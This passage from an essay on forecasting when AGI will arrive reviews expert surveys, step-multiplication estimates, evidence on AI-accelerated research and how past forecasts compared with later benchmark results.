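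In *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, Häggström (2026) replies to a stronger version of this argument from the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi. She says that nobody knows how to build a machine smarter than people, because anyone who knew would already have built one, so there is no rational basis for worrying about it. Häggström objects that this reasoning would apply to every technology that doesn't exist yet. On September 11, 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed getting power from atoms as "moonshine". The next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, and the first atomic bombs exploded 12 years later.

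The example shows that a leading expert's confidence that something is far off can be worthless, but not that such things usually arrive soon. Physicists have understood the basic principle of fusion power since before the Second World War and began trying to build reactors in the 1950s, yet no fusion power station sells electricity. Fission would suggest that a missing idea takes a decade or so to arrive, but 70 years of work on fusion have not produced a commercial power station even though the principle was known from the start.

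### Whether AI will shorten the search

The past gaps between breakthroughs all came before machines could do research. If AI can now look for the next paradigm, dates based on those gaps may be much too late. The evidence that AI can do this is mixed.

Google DeepMind has given two rather different accounts of its progress. In October 2026, it reported no significant speed-up, although AI was writing most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One Gemini 4 model scored above the trend, but the company credited more computing power and organisational investment. At the end of November, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor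 in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

Both accounts could be true. If each improvement is harder than the last, a lab might need a lot of help from AI just to keep improving at a steady rate, as the chip industry needed more and more researchers. But the October report contained measurements, and an executive has commercial reasons to tell an interviewer that the company's AI is improving itself.

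AI does much better when the goal is clear. In August 2026 Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* that AI agents at Anthropic had reduced ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery, in small models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. The agents could measure each behaviour, so they could try a method, see whether the score improved and try again.

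Inventing a training method seems to be harder for AI agents. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI asked agents to find a new way of training models. The goal was to match the gains from a recent human invention that lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents had never seen the paper that introduced it. They used thousands of dollars' worth of computer time on experiments, but their best method achieved only 15% of the human method's improvement. These are early results and cover only one invention, so others might be easier. However, this one refined existing methods, and a new paradigm would presumably be harder to find.

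Models are also poor at telling which research is worth doing. In the TASTE test, by Baig, Joren and Benton, a model sees two proposals for AI safety research and has to pick the one that experts preferred. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, a score that random guessing would match or beat about one time in 25. The researchers estimated that a person would agree with the experts 77% of the time. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with three newer models, two scored close to chance and one below it.

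This weakness would matter most in a search for a new paradigm. There is no equivalent of a proof checker for ideas about how intelligence works. An agent could still test each idea with a small experiment and keep whatever scored best, as the agents at Anthropic did. But an agent doing this in the 1990s would probably have rejected neural networks, because other methods often did as well or better with the computers and data of the time.

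People who study these questions still disagree about how soon AI will overcome such problems. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo estimated the chance that a rapid burst of self-improvement will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put it at around 20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50%. Even Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040, more than a century before Hanson's median for human-level AI.

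## Surveys and forecasts

Hanson's median of 2150 and Erdil's of 2040 are two people's opinions. Surveys show how many other AI researchers share them, though the answers depend heavily on the question asked.

### Whether scaling is enough

In March 2025 AAAI, an international society of AI researchers, published a study of the field's future by 24 experts, including Brooks. The study included a survey. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 76% of respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current AI approaches would produce AGI. According to AAAI (2025), 475 people took part. About 20% were students, 67% worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research, and just over half were in North America.

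Fewer than 475 people probably answered the AGI question, because respondents chose which topics to comment on. Of the respondents, 55% answered the questions on reasoning, 36% answered those on the topic of the chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*, and 31% answered those on robots and other embodied AI. If a similar share answered the AGI questions, the 76% comes from roughly 150 to 260 people. Most university researchers can't afford to train the largest models, so they have some reason to hope that ideas matter more than computing power, while researchers at AI companies have some reason to hope for the opposite.

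"Current AI approaches" is also vague. The Decoder's headline narrows it to language models, but the question covered everything in use. OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, while the panel was at work, and it is unclear whether respondents counted its new kind of training as current. Few people had yet seen the results of scaling it up.

The question was about method and didn't mention dates. A respondent could answer "very unlikely" whether they expected AGI in 2028, after one more training technique, or in 300 years. The result is good evidence that most academics accepted the insufficiency claim in early 2025, but it is no evidence for the long-delay claim.

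The study also suggests what these researchers thought was missing. When asked how much of a system with human-level reasoning would have to consist of symbolic techniques, 61.8% chose at least half. This seems to support Marcus's hybrid, but it is hard to know what the percentage would measure. A language model that writes a proof and has Lean check it could be 1% symbolic if you count the computation, or 90% if you count the steps of the argument. The panel's doubts about scaling evidently didn't lead it to doubt AGI. The chapter on embodied AI concludes that "there seem to be no intrinsic obstacles" to machines that act in the world as well as people do, and that researchers may already have most of the building blocks.

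### The whole range of dates

AI Impacts, which also collected Hanson's answers, has surveyed researchers about AI timelines since 2016. For its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, it wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues the year before and offered them $50 each. Of those it reached, 2,778 (15%) replied. Authors with more than 1,000 citations were about two-thirds as likely to reply as the rest.

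*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, defines "high-level machine intelligence", the subject of its main question, as unaided machines that can do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This is a higher standard than most definitions of AGI, since a machine that matched people at everything but cost more to run would not meet it. Another group of respondents estimated when machines would be able to take over every occupation.

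| Survey | Every task: 10% chance by | Every task: 50% chance by | Every task: 90% chance by | Every occupation: 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | – | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2288 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2186 | 2116 |

The 90% dates come from AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), a list of 20 surveys that the project has kept up to date.

News reports usually quote only the 50% date. To see what it leaves out, it helps to know how AI Impacts calculates it. Each person gives three pairs of numbers, for example a 10% chance within five years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 60. AI Impacts finds the smooth curve of a standard type, called a gamma distribution, that comes closest to the three points. It then averages everyone's curves:

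$$\bar{F}(t) = \frac{F_1(t) + F_2(t) + \cdots + F_n(t)}{n}$$

Here *Fᵢ(t)* is the chance, according to person *i*, that the machines will exist within *t* years.

An average like this can reach 50% within a few decades and still leave a large chance of waiting more than a century. Take two people. The first thinks the chance that we are still waiting halves every ten years, and the second thinks it halves every hundred. Their average chance that we are still waiting after *t* years is

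$$\frac{1}{2}\left(2^{-t/10} + 2^{-t/100}\right)$$

Two experts could each estimate the probability that AGI still hasn't arrived after a given number of years, with the first expert's estimate halving every 10 years and the second's every 100 years. The average of the two falls to 50% after 26 years, so the headline would be that experts expect AGI in 26 years. But after a century, the first expert's estimate is 0.1% and the second's is 50%, so the average is still 25%. It takes 232 years to fall to 10%.

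The real forecast is lopsided in the same way. Counting from 2023, it reaches 10% after four years, 50% after 24 years and 90% after 163 years. It is still below 90% in 2123, so respondents on average gave more than a 10% chance to a wait of over a century. The average doesn't show whether a few people were sure of a long wait or many thought one possible. Grace and colleagues plot a random sample of the individual curves, which differ enormously.

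The distant dates are less reliable than the near ones, though. AI Impacts asked half the respondents for the chance that the machines would exist in 10, 20 and 40 years, so the part of their curves beyond 40 years, which runs to 2186, is an extrapolation. A gamma curve also can't represent the view that AGI may be impossible, because it always climbs towards 100%. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that fitting the curves and combining them both require several judgement calls.

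### Tasks, occupations and other wordings

The gap between the last two columns of the table is the strangest result in these surveys. In 2023 the 50% date was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, and the gap was even wider in 2022. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should be able to take over every occupation, or very nearly.

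The date for occupations was 93 years away, so people asked about occupations thought a wait of more than a century was nearly as likely as not. People asked the other question thought such a wait was fairly unlikely.

Grace and colleagues don't know why the question about occupations produced later dates than the question about tasks. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after several others that asked when machines would replace lorry drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers. Respondents also had to name a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured a midwife or a judge may well give a later date than someone thinking about "every task" in the abstract. If that explains the gap, the later date might be the more carefully considered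 one, since both definitions cover the hardest cases.

The other difference in wording has a clearer effect. Answers from people asked for the year by which they would give a 50% chance implied a wait of 17 years for every task, compared with 34 years when people were given fixed years and asked for the chances. AI Impacts also asked a version of Hanson's question about past progress. Assuming that progress continues at a constant speed, the answers gave a median of 19 years, far less than Hanson's estimate of centuries.

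The researchers' expectations in October 2023 were 17, 19, 34 or 93 years, depending on the question. Even careful readers can mix up which question produced which date. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, notes the 69-year gap but describes the 2047 forecast as being about machines that do most jobs as well as a typical person. That definition comes from an older survey and is much easier to meet.

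*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly surveys of a standing panel of computer scientists, economists and people in the AI industry, whose forecasts the institute can later score. The median expert expects AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. AI could have an effect that large without becoming AGI.

This panel has had trouble with wording too. The discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* records a correction to one of its headline results. The institute first presented panellists' answers as the probability of each kind of AI progress, but panellists had predicted how the panel would later describe that progress. The two numbers can differ, because someone who is 70% sure that progress will be moderate might expect 90% of the panel to call it that.

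### How many people answer "never"

Few surveys have let people answer that AGI will never arrive. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports one that did, carried out in 2012 and 2013. Müller and Bostrom used the easier definition, a machine that can do most jobs "at least as well as a typical human", and asked 170 people when such a machine would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely to exist. Two people answered "never" for 10%, seven for 50% and 28 for 90%.

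The 28 respondents who ticked "never" for 90% didn't necessarily think AGI was impossible. A person who thinks there is an 80% chance that someone will eventually build such a machine should also tick "never" for 90%. Only the two who ticked "never" for 10% came close to claiming that AGI is impossible. But Müller and Bostrom found many of their respondents at conferences about AGI, which few people attend if they think it can't exist.

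The answers were very different at a 2006 Dartmouth conference marking 50 years of AI, where the organisers asked when computers would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who answered, 50 said "never" and another 50 said it would take more than 50 years, according to results reproduced by Müller and Bostrom. AI Impacts notes that the audience included academics from other fields and several dozen students. The question was also much more demanding, because "every aspect" might include a sense of humour or being moved by music, and a machine doesn't need either to do most human jobs.

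In a 2019 poll, the market research firm Emerj asked 32 researchers with doctorates when they expected the singularity, and 21%, or about seven people, said it would probably never happen. The poll is still cited for that figure. But "the singularity" usually means an explosive, self-reinforcing rise in machine intelligence, so someone could expect AGI by 2040 and still have answered "never".

The best-known collection of long estimates comes from *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), for which Martin Ford interviewed 23 prominent people in AI and asked each for the year by which AGI would have a 50% chance of existing. Only 18 gave a year, and 16 of them asked to remain anonymous. The other two, Ray Kurzweil and Brooks, gave the earliest date (2029) and the latest (2200). The mean was 2099, and seven of the 18 chose 2118 or later.

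Ford picked his subjects himself, and 18 guesses are too few to represent the field. The mean also gives extra weight to extreme answers; without Brooks's, it would be about 2093. Still, the respondents were leaders of the field, and more than a third of them put a 50 percent chance of AGI at least a century away, so the long-delay claim was a respectable minority position in 2018. Some of Ford's interviewees have since changed their minds. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2023 that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years off or even further, and no longer did.

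### Multiplying the steps to AGI

A forecaster can also break AGI into the things that would have to happen first, estimate the chance of each and multiply. The best-known attempt is *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), by Ari Allyn-Feuer, who worked at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, who worked at OpenAI. They wanted to know whether AI would be able to do nearly all valuable human work, including physical work, for no more than $25 an hour by 2043. They thought this required ten things:

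| What has to happen by 2043 | Their estimate |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| Researchers find a way for AGIs to learn faster than people do | 40% |
| The cost of running one falls below $25 an hour | 16% |
| Companies invent cheap, capable robots and make them in large numbers | 60% |
| Chip and electricity production expand enormously | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
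| Delays caused by AI itself do not | 90% |
| War does not | 70% |
| Pandemics do not | 90% |
| A severe depression does not | 95% |

The product of the ten probabilities is 0.4%, although seven of them are 60% or higher. Multiplying ten probabilities gives a much lower number even when each one is high. Ten steps at 90% each give 35%, ten at 80% give 11%, and ten at 60% give 0.6%.

The method is sound if each figure is the chance of that step given that all the earlier ones have happened. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders said that theirs were, but such figures are very hard to estimate, because success at one step is a sign that others are easier than they looked. Suppose there is an even chance that we live in a world where AGI is easy, in which each of ten steps has a 90% chance, or in a world where it is hard, in which each has a 30% chance. Someone looking at any one step by itself will correctly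 put it at 60%, and multiplying ten of those gives 0.6%. The right answer is

$$\frac{1}{2} \times 0.9^{10} + \frac{1}{2} \times 0.3^{10} \approx 17\%$$

This is nearly 30 times as much. After the first few successes, the forecaster should conclude that the world is probably the easy one and raise the remaining figures to almost 90%.

A list of steps also leaves out alternative ways to get past each one. If every step with a 60% chance of success has a second, independent route with the same chance, the chance of getting past that step is 1 − 0.4², or 84%. The chance of getting past ten such steps is again 17%.

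Both problems affect the actual list. A company can train a model once and copy it a million times, so an AGI may not have to learn faster than a person. The third step, cost, has the lowest figure but looks much easier than in 2023. The physics calculations that GPT-6 Astra solved for under $3 each would take an expert up to a day or so, and eight hours at $25 an hour come to $200. These calculations are only one kind of work, and much of it was arithmetic and algebra with a definite answer. But if the cost step were certain, the product would rise from 0.4% to 2.5%. Anyone who defines AGI by intellectual work can also leave out the robot step, which raises the product to about 4%. Leaving out faster learning as well raises it to 10%.

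Ten per cent is still low, and wars or regulation could hold AI back. But the paper was about 2043, and a tiny chance of AGI by then would be compatible with its arrival in 2060. The same arithmetic can also make a long delay look unlikely. For AGI to take more than a century, ten decades must pass without it. If each decade has an 80% chance of passing without AGI, the chance that all ten do is 11%. The same objection applies. If AGI fails to arrive for five decades, it is probably harder than people thought, and the chance that the sixth also passes without it should be higher than 80%.

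### How forecasts have turned out

The fairest way to judge forecasters is to compare their predictions with what happens. In August 2025 Todd joined the Forecasting Research Institute's panel and made several predictions, which he scored in October 2026. One was about FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. Todd, who was more optimistic than most of the panel, expected AI to solve 32% of the problems by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI had solved 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

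Todd also underestimated progress on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. He forecast 23% for the end of 2026, again well above the average forecast, and AI reached 53% a year early. Most of the forecasters also expected that by the end of 2026 AI would be able to complete software tasks that take a person three hours four times out of five, and it could do so by April.

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. He had expected progress to slow partway back to its pre-2024 pace, and it didn't. He also hadn't appreciated that benchmark scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve, on which going from 2% to 4% is about as big an advance as going from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who counts percentage points will therefore see little progress at the bottom of the curve and be surprised by how fast scores rise in the middle.

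Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers a different group of forecasters, who did better. Their median prediction for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Their predictions were 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking, and more than 12 points too low on using a computer for simple tasks. They already knew that o3 had just raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to about 24%. Even so, it is odd that they expected a higher score by the end of 2025 than Todd, an optimist on his panel, later expected by the end of 2026.

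A few people expected faster progress than has occurred. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025, AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By July they thought 75% was closer. But the scenario underestimated revenue. It had the leading AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, and Todd puts Anthropic's annualized revenue that month at around $65 billion. Todd adds that most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on employment or economic growth yet.

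All these scores are compatible with a long delay. If AGI needs an idea that nobody has had, rapid improvement by known methods on tests they can pass doesn't show that AGI is close. Deutsch's position, for example, doesn't depend on any forecast about FrontierMath.

The errors do matter for distant dates based on a general sense of how fast AI moves, as survey answers mostly are. In December 2024 AI Impacts surveyed over 1,000 researchers again. Todd reports that their median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium problems, was about 2054. AI did so 21 months after the survey. Researchers who expected that to take 30 years are not a reliable source for a date like 2186. Todd himself, in 2025, put the chance of it happening by the end of 2027 at 7%. When Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted in July 2025 that it would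 happen soon, Marcus called this "pure fantasy".

That doesn't mean all their dates are too late. Grace and colleagues found that researchers had moved their predictions later for 15 of the 18 tasks that appeared in both the 2016 and 2023 surveys. The researchers also gave later dates for replacing lorry drivers, surgeons and shop assistants. AI can check its own work most easily in mathematics, so a 28-year error there is weak evidence about when a machine will be able to run a nursing home.

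Only one survey is old enough to test a 50-year forecast. In 1972 Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, asked 67 computer scientists when a computer would show intelligence at adult human level. Fewer than a third expected it by 1992, almost a third chose 2022, and the rest thought it would take more than 50 years. The first group was wrong. If Huang is right that AGI arrived in September 2026, the second group missed by only four years. If ARC Prize is right that nobody has yet shown it, only the third group could still be right.
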